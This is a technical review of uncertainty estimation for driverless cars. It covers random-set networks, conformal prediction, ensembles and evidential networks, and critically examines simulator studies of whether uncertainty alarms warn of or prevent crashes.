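A variant called deep deterministic uncertainty estimates how densely the training examples are packed around the new object's features. It treats low density as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax output as aleatoric uncertainty. A blurred figure seen through a wet lens could have high density, because the training data includes many similar blurs, and also high entropy. A sharp picture of a motorised tricycle should have low density, even if the softmax output gives 99% to "car".

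### Belief in sets of classes

All the methods so far start by assigning probabilities to single classes. A random set lets the software assign probability to a group of classes without dividing it among the members. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a die whose 1 and 2 faces are covered. If either face comes up, an observer learns only that the result was 1 or 2, and a random set records the result as the group {1, 2}.

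The probability assigned to a set A is its mass, m(A), and all the masses sum to 1. Two quantities follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = total mass of all sets that lie entirely inside A

Pl(A) = total mass of all sets that share at least one class with A

Bel is short for belief and Pl for plausibility. As *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, they are lower and upper limits on the probability of A:

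Bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Pl(A)

Suppose a car detects someone standing astride a bicycle at the kerb, and its classes are "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "post". An ordinary network outputs 0.5 for "cyclist", 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "post". A random-set network outputs a belief of 0.1 in {cyclist}, 0.1 in {pedestrian} and 1 in {cyclist, pedestrian}. The belief in the pair includes the mass of the two single classes, so the mass on the pair itself is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 0.8. The lower probability of "pedestrian" is 0.1, the mass on that class alone. The upper probability is 0.1 + 0.8, or 0.9, because all the mass on the pair could belong to "pedestrian".

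| Mass | Probability of "pedestrian" | Probability of "cyclist or pedestrian" | Single estimate for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on {cyclist}, 0.5 on {pedestrian} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 on {cyclist}, 0.1 on {pedestrian}, 0.8 on {cyclist, pedestrian} | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 on {cyclist, pedestrian, post} | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 |

The first row is the ordinary network's output. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022), an early proposal for these networks, describes ordinary probabilities as the special case in which all the mass is on single classes, so the lower and upper probabilities are equal. The last column shows the result of dividing each set's mass equally among its members, for a planner that needs a single number. This result is the same in the first two rows.

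The second row could be useful to a car. The object is certainly a person of some kind, so the car should give it room, but the software has little basis for predicting whether it will move like a cyclist or a pedestrian. In the third row, the software can't rule out that the object is a post.

The lower and upper probabilities define a credal set, which contains every list of probabilities that fits within the limits. Other methods also produce credal sets, such as credal deep ensembles, in which each network outputs an interval for every class instead of a single probability. Gillis and Trappenberg report that these ensembles recognise unfamiliar images better than ordinary ones, but engineers still have to train and run several networks.

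To train a random-set network, engineers replace the last layers of an ordinary classifier with layers that have one output for each set of classes. The target for a set is 1 if it contains the true class and 0 if it does not. With 100 classes there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, far too many for separate outputs. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues therefore keep all 100 single classes and add only the 200 larger sets whose members have the most similar features. If the procedure leaves out {cyclist, pedestrian}, the network can't put mass on that pair.

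If the training data include thousands of people astride bicycles, half labelled "cyclist" and half "pedestrian", the loss with these targets is lowest when the network outputs a belief of 0.5 in each class and 1 in the pair. The mass on the pair is then zero, as in the first row of the table. So the gap between lower and upper probability should close for a familiar ambiguity, as it ought to. But every training image has one definite label, and nothing in the targets forces the gap to open for an unfamiliar object, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

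The experiments are encouraging for easy cases. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The average gap for the most likely class was 0.007 on test photographs of the same kind, 0.26 on pictures of house numbers and 0.59 on landscapes and buildings. In a harder test, a network with 1,000 classes had a gap of 0.27 on photographs of objects outside those classes, barely above the 0.24 on familiar photographs. With entropy as the measure instead, the random-set network gave a random unfamiliar photograph a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one about 60% of the time, compared with 55% for an ensemble of five networks and 50% for guessing.

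A random-set network also has no output for "none of these classes". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the method, explains that training gives no belief to the empty set because a network can't learn when to use it from labelled examples of known classes. When shown a horse, the network can at best put its mass on a large set, as in the third row, even though every member of that set is wrong.

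### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the output of an existing classifier and returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a guaranteed frequency. Engineers set aside n labelled examples not used for training. For each, they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new input, the software returns every class whose score is no higher than q.

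With 999 examples and an α of 5%, q is the 950th score. If that score is 0.7, the software returns every class with a probability of at least 0.3. It would return {cyclist, pedestrian} for the person astride the bicycle, but only {person} for the example in the first section, where the classifier gave "person" a probability of 0.936.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true class) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that reordering all 1,000 would not change their joint probability. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one will need larger sets.

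Exchangeability is hard to satisfy on the road. Calibration examples from San Francisco are not exchangeable with scenes from a Boston winter, and Taylor and colleagues found that clear-day thresholds failed at night. Consecutive video frames also contain far less information than the same number of separate scenes. At 10 frames per second, 999 consecutive frames cover less than two minutes of one street.

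The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it applies to the average over all scenes. If 90% of scenes are in daylight and the rest are at night, prediction sets that contain the true class in 99% of daylight scenes can miss it in 41% of night scenes and still reach 95% coverage overall. Gillis and Trappenberg say the method does not guarantee the stronger property of coverage for every kind of input.

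Manchingal and colleagues (2025) argue that conformal prediction essentially models aleatoric uncertainty. This seems fair for the basic method. If a network gives a horse a 99% probability of being a cyclist, the conformal set is {cyclist}, which looks like certainty.

The same ranking may be more useful for setting an alarm on another measure, such as distance from the training data. If the alarm sounds whenever this distance exceeds the 950th of 999 familiar values, ranked from smallest to largest, at most 5% of familiar frames will trigger it. At 10 frames per second, a 5% rate would still mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. To guarantee an average of no more than one an hour, engineers would need about 36,000 exchangeable calibration scenes, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover how many unfamiliar scenes the alarm catches.

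### Estimating uncertainty at driving speed

The methods place very different demands on a car's computer:

| Method | Networks to store | Full runs per frame | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 10 to 50 | None in training, if the network already uses dropout |
| Deep ensemble | About 5 | About 5 | Training every network |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Sometimes a set of unfamiliar training images |
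| Distance or density | 1 | 1 | Constrained training; fitting class centres or densities |
| Random-set network | 1 | 1 | Choosing the sets before training |
| Conformal prediction | None extra | None extra | Fresh labelled data for calibration |

In 2017, Kendall and Gal's graphics chip took 150 milliseconds to process one image. Fifty dropout runs in sequence would take 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 100 metres. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested doing the runs simultaneously to avoid any delay, but Kendall and Gal found this difficult in practice because many copies of a large network do not fit in a chip's memory. Chips have become much faster since then, but every extra run still takes up capacity that developers could use for a larger network or more cameras. In 2020, Feng and colleagues judged Monte Carlo dropout infeasible for critical real-time systems.

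Manchingal and colleagues report that the random-set network took 1.91 milliseconds per image, the same as an ordinary network, while an ensemble of five took more than 13 seconds. Running the ordinary network five times should take only about 10 milliseconds, so the 13-second figure probably reflects how they set up the test.

One way to reduce the computation needed for repeated runs is to vary only the last layers of a network. The software computes the features once and reruns only those layers. If they account for 2% of the work, 50 repetitions roughly double the total instead of multiplying it by 50. Gillis and Trappenberg describe recent designs, some from 2026, that combine several final layers with dropout in this way. But all the repetitions share the same features, so if the features make a horse look like a cyclist, every final layer starts from that mistake.

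In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated runs altogether. They consider that both sampling and evidential methods require too much computation for a car that must react quickly, though this objection is much stronger for sampling, since an evidential network needs only one run. Their system predicts a variance for each part of the camera and lidar data in a single run. They train it by adding artificial faults, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, and recording how badly each fault damages each part of the data. The network learns to output a higher variance where the damage is worse. The system then gives those parts less weight when it plans a path, so it can still use the rest of the camera data when there is a droplet on the lens. It also outputs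 an uncertainty for the planned path.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *UECP*, take a similar approach for vehicles that share sensor data. They divide the ground into squares 0.4 metres wide, count the lidar points in each, and train a network to output high uncertainty for squares with few points. Each vehicle can then rely more on a neighbour that has a better view.

Both systems are fast because they estimate the quality of the sensor data, so they mostly measure aleatoric uncertainty. Neither is designed to detect a well-lit object that the network has never learned about. A motorised tricycle a few metres away returns plenty of lidar points, so the system of Yang and colleagues should give it a low uncertainty even if there were no tricycles in its training data. To detect that kind of ignorance, a car would still need one of the other methods, such as a small ensemble or a measure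 of distance from the training data.

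## Do uncertainty estimates warn before a driving system fails?

An ensemble might raise an alarm when a motorised tricycle appears, but the alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to act and rarely goes off in ordinary driving. Researchers have tested such alarms mainly in simulators, where a car can crash hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

Experiments on uncertainty estimates support claims of different strengths. An experiment may show that the car fails more often when the estimate is high, that the estimate rises when a scene is unlike the training data, or that a car that acts on the estimate crashes less. One of these results doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an estimate that rises at every busy junction could identify the harder parts of ordinary driving and still be low for a horse in the road. Even an estimate that rises before every failure won't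 prevent crashes if the car has no safe way to respond.

### Crashes in a simulator

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested an end-to-end network that chose a steering angle from the images of a single front camera. It drove at about 15 mph in Udacity's driving simulator. They trained two versions on about 24,500 images. One output the angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 narrow ranges of angle. Both estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using 128 runs per image.

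They first tested 200 single images. On each, they drew the predicted angle as a straight line and judged by eye whether it would take the car off the road within about three seconds. In the version that chose between ranges, the mutual information (the disagreement between runs) was higher for a random unsafe image than for a random safe one 77% of the time. In the other version, the variance of the angle was higher for the unsafe image 64% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50% in either case.

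Michelmore and colleagues then let the car drive until it crashed, and compared its uncertainty shortly before crashes with its uncertainty before normal driving. Mutual information worked best three seconds ahead. A threshold that caught 73% of crashes also raised an alarm in 28% of normal cases. If one moment in 100 came three seconds before a crash, only about one alarm in 39 would be right. The researchers also seem to have chosen the threshold on the same data they used to measure these rates, so the rates probably overstate how well the warning works.

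The lead times listed for five crashes may overstate how early the warning came. Mutual information first passed a threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact, but if more than a quarter of normal moments are above that threshold, it will often pass it by chance at some point in seven seconds. The clearest peak came 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before the crash.

Even the better version crashed up to once a lap, apparently on the kind of track it had trained on. The experiment therefore tested whether uncertainty estimates were higher in harder cases for a fairly weak driving system, and it provides little evidence about how well they work in new conditions.

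*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) presents a framework for computing a neural network controller's uncertainty with statistical guarantees fixed in advance. The guarantees cover how accurately engineers compute the network's uncertainty, but that uncertainty can still be low in a scene the network misreads.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a set of tests on unfamiliar roads in CARLA, another driving simulator. Networks learn to drive in one simulated town by imitating an automatic driver. CARNOVEL then tests them on abnormal turns, a busy town, hills and roundabouts, with ten randomised trials for each route. It measures how often the car reaches its destination, how many infractions it commits per kilometre and how far it gets. This is a stricter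 test than counting alarms, because high uncertainty estimates don't improve the scores unless the car also drives better.

### Bad weather and faulty networks

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the Udacity simulator again for a much larger test. They trained networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving to keep a car in its lane at up to 30 mph. In the test drives, the car left the track 265 times in total. Some drives were in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others were in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group was in sunny weather, but researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the network driving the car.

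The researchers set each alarm threshold using only sunny laps, so they needed no examples of failure. They compared ensembles and dropout with two earlier detectors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct sunny images, and raises an alarm when a reconstruction is poor. ThirdEye uses maps of the parts of the image that most influence the driving network.

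The table shows the percentage of failures each method caught, then the percentage of its alarms that were correct. Both are averages over alarms raised one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Method | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
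| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |

Ensembles did best overall. But Grewal and colleagues claim in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", which is too strong for the ensemble of five, because more than half of its alarms in the extreme-weather test were false. It still got 87 out of 100 in that test on the combined score they use to rank the methods, which counts missed failures much more heavily than false alarms. The ensemble of 50 had no false alarms in that test, but a car could hardly run 50 large networks at once.

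A bigger problem with the weather results is that Grewal and colleagues may have counted false alarms only on sunny laps. They describe counting them on sunny laps, but also say that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, which is hard to reconcile with this. If they did count only on sunny laps, a detector that sounded whenever it snowed would catch every failure in snow and record no false alarms. To find out whether an ensemble does more than recognise snow, researchers would have to count its alarms on snowy stretches that the car handled well.

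The results for faulty networks are better evidence, because the weather was sunny whether or not the car failed. The ensemble of five caught 92% of these failures with no false alarms. SelfOracle caught 57%, presumably because the images looked familiar until the car was close to the edge.

However, the ensembles were probably not driving. Grewal and colleagues took recorded drives from an earlier study and trained new networks for the ensembles, which then scored the images. So the experiment suggests that disagreement among several working networks can reveal that another network is steering the car off the road. A separate monitor could use this, but the experiment doesn't show that a network's uncertainty reveals its own faults.

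Earlier warnings were less reliable. In milder weather, the ensemble of five caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. Previous work in the same simulator found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. One second leaves much less margin, since the car travels about 13 metres in that time. The alarms did not change how the car drove, so the experiment tested only how well they predicted failures.

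### Ranking hard cases

A more recent study, *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), has much stronger evidence on ranking. The researchers trained simulated cars by letting them drive among copies of themselves. The cars received positions, speeds and road layouts directly from the simulator, so they could not misread an image. In each training run, half the cars earned an extra reward for raising the epistemic uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, and the other half learned to cope with the awkward situations that resulted. The researchers estimated this uncertainty with five dropout runs.

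After training, Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty. In the group with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% of drives failed, meaning that the car collided, left the road or did not finish. The rate rose with every group and reached 14.96% in the highest.

The ranking is clear, but an alarm based on it would still miss many failures. The reported overall rates of collisions, leaving the road and not finishing add up to about 3.6%. If those rates cover the same drives, an alarm that sounded only for the highest group would miss about three-fifths of all failures. In addition, 85% of its alarms would be for drives that went well.

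Marvi and colleagues also converted uncertainty into a probability of failure, using a curve fitted to drives on 1,000 training maps. On 10,000 other maps, the expected calibration error was 0.014, meaning that the predicted and actual failure rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The difference between the groups is more informative than this error, because failures were rare and a forecast that ignored uncertainty and gave every drive a 3.6% chance of failure would have a calibration error close to zero.

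This experiment also probably didn't test unfamiliar conditions. The cars had not trained on the 10,000 maps, but those maps came from the same Waymo dataset as the training maps, and the same trained policy controlled all the traffic. The setup is a fair way to test ranking, and it prevents the policy from succeeding by memorising particular maps. But it doesn't show how the uncertainty estimate would change if the car met something that its training had left out.

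The researchers could have tested this, because they also ran their cars on maps from two other datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2. They report how well the cars drove there, but they give the uncertainty groups and the calibration error only for the Waymo maps. These results would be particularly informative for Argoverse 2. By the researchers' main score, which requires reaching the goal without a collision, the cars succeeded in 82% of drives there, compared with 99% on the Waymo maps. If uncertainty had stayed low while failures increased this much, the fitted probabilities would have been badly wrong.

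Marvi and colleagues also ranked whole drives, not moments within them, and they don't report how long before a failure the uncertainty rose. Some drives could have ended up in the highest group because uncertainty rose in the last second before a collision, too late for a useful warning.

### A racing car that slows down

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, connected an uncertainty estimate to the speed of a real car, a driverless racing car from a student competition that follows tracks marked with coloured cones. The car's main software finds the cones and plans a path. A random-set network runs alongside it and sorts each camera image into one of seven classes: straight, or a left or right bend that is easy, medium or hard.

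The researchers split 919 labelled images into 735 for training and tuning and 184 for testing. They used a separate set of 268 ambiguous images only for testing. These showed cones placed at random, fallen cones, or layouts in which the intended direction was unclear.

On the 184 ordinary test images, the random-set network was right on 139 (75.5%), a standard network on 125 (67.9%) and a Bayesian network on 104 (56.5%). The random-set network's lead of 14 images over the standard one is encouraging, but it could change considerably with a larger test. With so few images, each percentage has a sampling error of about six or seven points either way.

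Many of the random-set network's mistakes were between neighbouring classes, such as easy and medium right-hand bends. When Manchingal and colleagues merged the classes into left, straight and right, the random-set network's accuracy rose to 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the Bayesian network and 81.1% for the standard one. Confusing an easy bend with a medium one may matter little at low speed, but at racing speed it could take the car off the track.

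The network's entropy was generally higher on the ambiguous images than on the ordinary ones, and the researchers judged that this network separated the two sets better than the others did. They compared distributions but did not state how many ambiguous images a given threshold would catch. They had left these layouts out of training, so the result is some evidence that the estimate detects new conditions. The test is mild, though, because the images contain the same cones and kind of ground as the training images.

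They then used entropy to scale the speed that the planner requested:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed | Number of equally likely classes with this entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | Fewer than 4.6 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 5.3 to 6.1 |
| 2.6 or more | 0% (throttle cut) | 6.1 to 7 |

The last column is a conversion that assumes the entropy is in bits. Manchingal and colleagues don't give a unit for these thresholds, which range from 2.2 to 2.6, but they must be in bits. Entropy is highest when all seven classes are equally likely, and that maximum is log₂ 7, or 2.81, in bits but only ln 7, or 1.95, in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Elsewhere the paper also gives an entropy of about 2.5 nats, which is impossible for seven classes and is presumably a slip.

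If entropy is measured in bits, all the thresholds are close to total ambiguity. The car would continue at the full requested speed even if the network gave a 50% probability to a hard left and 50% to a hard right, an entropy of 1 bit. It would do the same if four classes were equally likely, an entropy of 2 bits. A racing team may accept this, but on a public road a car should probably slow down well before the network is almost completely uncertain about where the road goes.

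The rule also doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy appears to come from the single list of probabilities that a random-set network can provide, and the rule doesn't use the gap between the network's lower and upper probabilities to choose the speed.

On an ordinary lap, the software left the planner's requested speed almost unchanged for about 35 seconds, then reduced it in more complex sections, at times almost to zero. On a track with random and fallen cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6, and the software kept the speed far below the planner's request for long periods.

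The rule may well have made the car safer, since slowing down usually makes a crash less likely and less severe. But Manchingal and colleagues did not measure how often the car crashed or left the track, with or without the rule. They show one speed trace for each track and don't compare the car with one that was slower throughout. The near-stops on the ordinary lap may also have been false alarms, since the cones there formed a normal track.

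### Does acting on the warning prevent crashes?

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021), an older study, did count collisions. It trained a simulated 12-metre truck by trial and error to cross a junction where it had to give way to other traffic. One version used ten networks, each of which estimated how well each possible action would turn out. If their estimates for the chosen action differed too much, the truck stopped before the junction if possible, and otherwise did what the networks recommended.

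During training, the crossing cars had a top speed of 15 metres per second (about 34 mph). Hoel and colleagues then raised it in steps to 25 metres per second (56 mph). Without the fallback, collisions increased significantly as the traffic got faster, but using the fallback with a strict limit on disagreement reduced them to almost zero. In one example, a car approached at 23 metres per second. The truck pulled out and caused a collision without the fallback, but avoided one with it.

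This is direct evidence that acting on epistemic uncertainty can reduce harm in new conditions. However, the truck also failed more often to cross within the 100 seconds allowed.

The conditions were favourable, though. The truck knew the exact position and speed of every visible vehicle. Only one thing had changed since training, and the networks received it as an unusually large number, which is much easier to detect than an unfamiliar object in an image. Waiting at the junction was also safe because nothing could hit the truck from behind.

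The researchers also found that the number of networks, and a setting that makes them differ from one another, had little effect on how well the truck drove in familiar traffic but a large effect on whether it detected dangerous situations in faster traffic. A company that tested its cars only in ordinary conditions might therefore not discover that their uncertainty estimates failed to warn of danger.

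It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the uncertainty estimate and how much from caution in general. These results are for dense traffic of the kind used in training:

| Truck | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on uncertainty | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Limit on aleatoric uncertainty | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Limits on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
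| Trained to avoid the worst outcomes, no limits | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

The truck in the last row uses a different version of the software, with no ensemble and no alarm. It learned to choose actions by their worst 10% of outcomes instead of by their average. This made it nearly as safe as the trucks with limits, and slightly faster. So in familiar traffic, a truck could get most of the improvement without an alarm, just by waiting longer. An alarm should help more in unfamiliar traffic, because it lets a truck be cautious only when it needs to be, but Hoel and colleagues don't report how the truck in the last row performed there.

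*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar fallback with camera and lidar data. A car in the CARLA simulator had to cross junctions without traffic lights, on layouts it had not trained on. It braked to a stop whenever its uncertainty was higher than in 90% of earlier readings. The best version succeeded in 76% of trials with this rule and 73.5% without it. However, results without the rule typically varied by about five points between runs, so the improvement may be due to chance. Another version succeeded in 71% of trials with the rule, compared with 72.6% for its best configuration without the rule.

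This fallback responded to aleatoric uncertainty, mainly about how other traffic would behave. Abouelazm and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty only in training, where high uncertainty of either kind triggered advice from an expert driving program. With this advice, the success rate rose from 67% to 73.5%. The car had to follow the advice for five steps at a time, since a single step made almost no difference. The researchers varied the amount and duration of the advice but didn't compare it with advice given at random moments, so their results don't show that timing it by uncertainty helped.

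Marvi and colleagues also used uncertainty only to train their cars, and their results on harm are mixed. Their main success score rose from 99.29% with ordinary training to 99.41% on the Waymo maps, and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2. But the collision rate on the Waymo maps also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%. A drive with a collision is not supposed to count as a success, yet 99.41% and 2.25% add up to more than 100%, so the two figures must use different definitions or count different drives. Until the discrepancy is explained, they are weak evidence that the training reduced harm.

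All these experiments were run in simulators or on closed tracks, although the Waymo maps came from recordings of public roads. To test an uncertainty estimate as an alarm, a company could run it over its fleet's logs and check whether it rose before hard braking or a request for remote help, and how often it rose when nothing went wrong. If some logs came from a city missing from the training data, the company could test detection as well as ranking.

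Logs are much less useful for measuring harm, because recorded traffic can't react when the car does something different. When Marvi and colleagues replayed recorded traffic around their car on the nuPlan maps, it collided in 9.5% of drives, and they attribute the high rate partly to the traffic's inability to react. To measure harm on real roads, a company would have to let the alarm control some cars and not others, with safety drivers in both groups. It would probably have to compare milder events, such as near misses, because serious crashes are so rare. It would probably also have to check that the cars with the alarm were not just driving more slowly.

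## Can the uncertainty estimate itself be trusted?

A road trial could show whether an alarm prevents crashes, but not whether the estimate that triggers it correctly measures the car's epistemic uncertainty. The estimate is much harder to check because nobody knows the correct value.

### No correct answer to compare with

Engineers can check a car's estimate of distance by measuring the distance, and a stated probability of 80% by collecting many such predictions and counting how many were right. They can't check epistemic uncertainty this way, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. There is some true frequency with which a certain kind of blurred shape is a person, but there is no true value for how unsure a network should be about that frequency, because this depends partly on what the network's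 designers assumed. For example, if they let the network fit the same data in more flexible ways, its epistemic uncertainty goes up.

Researchers therefore judge the estimates by proxies, such as whether an estimate is higher for unfamiliar images or whether accuracy improves when the system declines to answer uncertain cases. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) points out that a method can pass such tests for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. Declining uncertain cases improves accuracy whichever kind of uncertainty is involved, so that test reveals little about the epistemic part.

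The proxies also do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates worked about equally well, both for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for predicting noise in human labels. There were earlier signs of this in Kendall and Gal's pixel-labelling test, where unfamiliar images raised both measures.

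### Networks that share a mistake

Jiménez and colleagues argue that existing estimates leave out part of epistemic uncertainty, including bias, the systematic error that remains when engineers average the predictions of many retrained networks. Bias is common because developers deliberately stop networks from fitting their training data too closely.

Suppose five networks estimate distance, and each also outputs a variance for the noise. All five judge a vehicle's distance mainly from its width. A motorised tricycle is narrower than a car, so at 20 metres it looks like a car at 25 metres, and all five networks answer 25. The real noise has a standard deviation of only 1 metre. If the training data included some tricycles, training will have pushed the variance for them towards the average squared error:

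learned variance = true noise variance + (systematic error)² = 1 + 5² = 26

The networks agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero and all 26 square metres of variance count as noise, although a better model would remove nearly all the error. In the first section's example, the total variance was also 26, but 25 of that counted as epistemic because the networks were split between 15 and 25 metres.

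This may not matter much for braking, because the total uncertainty is about right. It could matter more to the engineers, who might conclude that better training wouldn't help. If the training data had contained no tricycles, training would not have raised the variance, so even the total uncertainty could be far too low.

Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern in an ensemble trained on artificial data. The data followed a curve that oscillated rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, but its members' predictions largely agreed, and they overestimated the noise.

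A deep ensemble also misses uncertainty that comes from the training data, because its members start from different random weights but learn from the same examples. Suppose three networks trained on one month's recordings estimate a distance as 19, 20 and 21 metres, and three trained on another month's estimate 24, 25 and 26. The variance within each group is 0.67 square metres and the variance between the two group averages is 6.25, for a total of 6.92. A company with only the first month's recordings would measure 0.67, about a tenth of the total.

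To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 artificial data sets and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten captured only the part of the variance that came from random differences in training. The other methods they tested also underestimated the variance, including ensembles that trained each member on a resampled version of the data.

The networks in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose each of five networks misses a pedestrian in 1% of the frames that contain one. If the misses were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian in one frame in 10 billion. But if half of each network's misses had a cause shared by all five, such as too few people in yellow clothing in the training data, they would all miss together in about one frame in 200, and an alarm based on disagreement would not go off. A sixth network trained on the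 same data would hardly help, but one trained on different data or using a different sensor might.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical fields to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, check for bias separately, and combine several methods. This is sensible advice, but the estimates can also be too high. Young analysed a linear model with more weights than training examples and found that the ensemble's variance depends on how widely engineers spread the random starting weights. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance, even when the data stay the same.

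Young also measured how far disagreement can fall when the true probability is either 10% or 90% and the examples available to the networks do not show which. An ensemble that represented this uncertainty properly would split between the two values, with a disagreement of 0.53 bit. Instead, all eight trained networks moved towards 50%. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bit early on to 0.0005 bit after 3,000 times as much training. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, because 50% is the right frequency over many such cases.

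This collapse occurs when training covers many versions of a problem, so every network learns the average answer. A driving ensemble trained on a single data set is probably closer to the linear case, where the networks disagree partly because they started from different random weights.

### Training a network to output its own uncertainty

Evidential networks learn to output their own uncertainty by minimising a loss on labelled examples, rather than inferring it from disagreement between predictions. Bengs and colleagues prove that the usual losses don't reward accurate estimates of that uncertainty.

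Suppose a network has to estimate the probability that a blurred shape is a person. It could output a definite 0.5. Or it could express doubt about the probability by giving equal weight to 0.3 and 0.7. If the shape is a person, and the loss is the squared error, the two answers score as follows:

Definite answer: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Divided answer: ½ × (1 − 0.3)² + ½ × (1 − 0.7)² = 0.29

The losses are the same if the shape is not a person. The divided answer is therefore worse by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of its two probabilities. Training that minimises this loss will remove the spread, whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. The other common loss, based on the logarithm of the probability, has the same flaw.

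Developers usually add a penalty for concentrated answers, multiplied by a weight λ that they choose. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with tosses of a fair coin. The table shows the uncertainty about the coin's probability of heads that minimised the loss, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance):

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
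| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The uncertainty was 4.9 after 1,000 tosses with λ at 0.1, and also 4.9 after 100,000 tosses with λ at 10. Multiplying λ by 100 had about the same effect as discarding 99% of the data. A network's uncertainty therefore depends heavily on λ, a setting for which the tosses provide no correct value.

Bengs and colleagues prove that a very small λ makes the network overconfident and that a very large one prevents it from settling on the truth. They acknowledge that their proofs may not rule out a range of values in between. They also suggest that learning at this level has to be Bayesian. That would require a prior, which also affects how uncertain the network ends up.

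In the simulation, the uncertainty fell as the tosses accumulated for each λ of 0.1 or more, so within one network a higher value might still indicate less data. This is more favourable than their theory, in which the penalty applies to every example and its influence doesn't fade. Even if higher values do indicate less data, the size of the number means little by itself, and engineers shouldn't compare it between networks with different settings.

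### When conditions change

A car most needs reliable uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar conditions, but an early large comparison suggested that the estimates are least reliable there. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They knew the correct labels, so they could check the classifiers' final probabilities directly, although this doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

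Calibration worsened with every method as the distortion increased. It worsened least with ensembles, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not have the same effect. Temperature scaling, a correction that engineers fit on familiar data, worked well for mild distortions but much less well for severe ones. On a separate advertising dataset, it was worse than no correction once the data had changed.

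Rankings on simple tasks also did not reliably predict performance on harder ones. A form of variational inference performed best on distorted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on larger tasks. A method that does well on a small benchmark may therefore do badly in a car.

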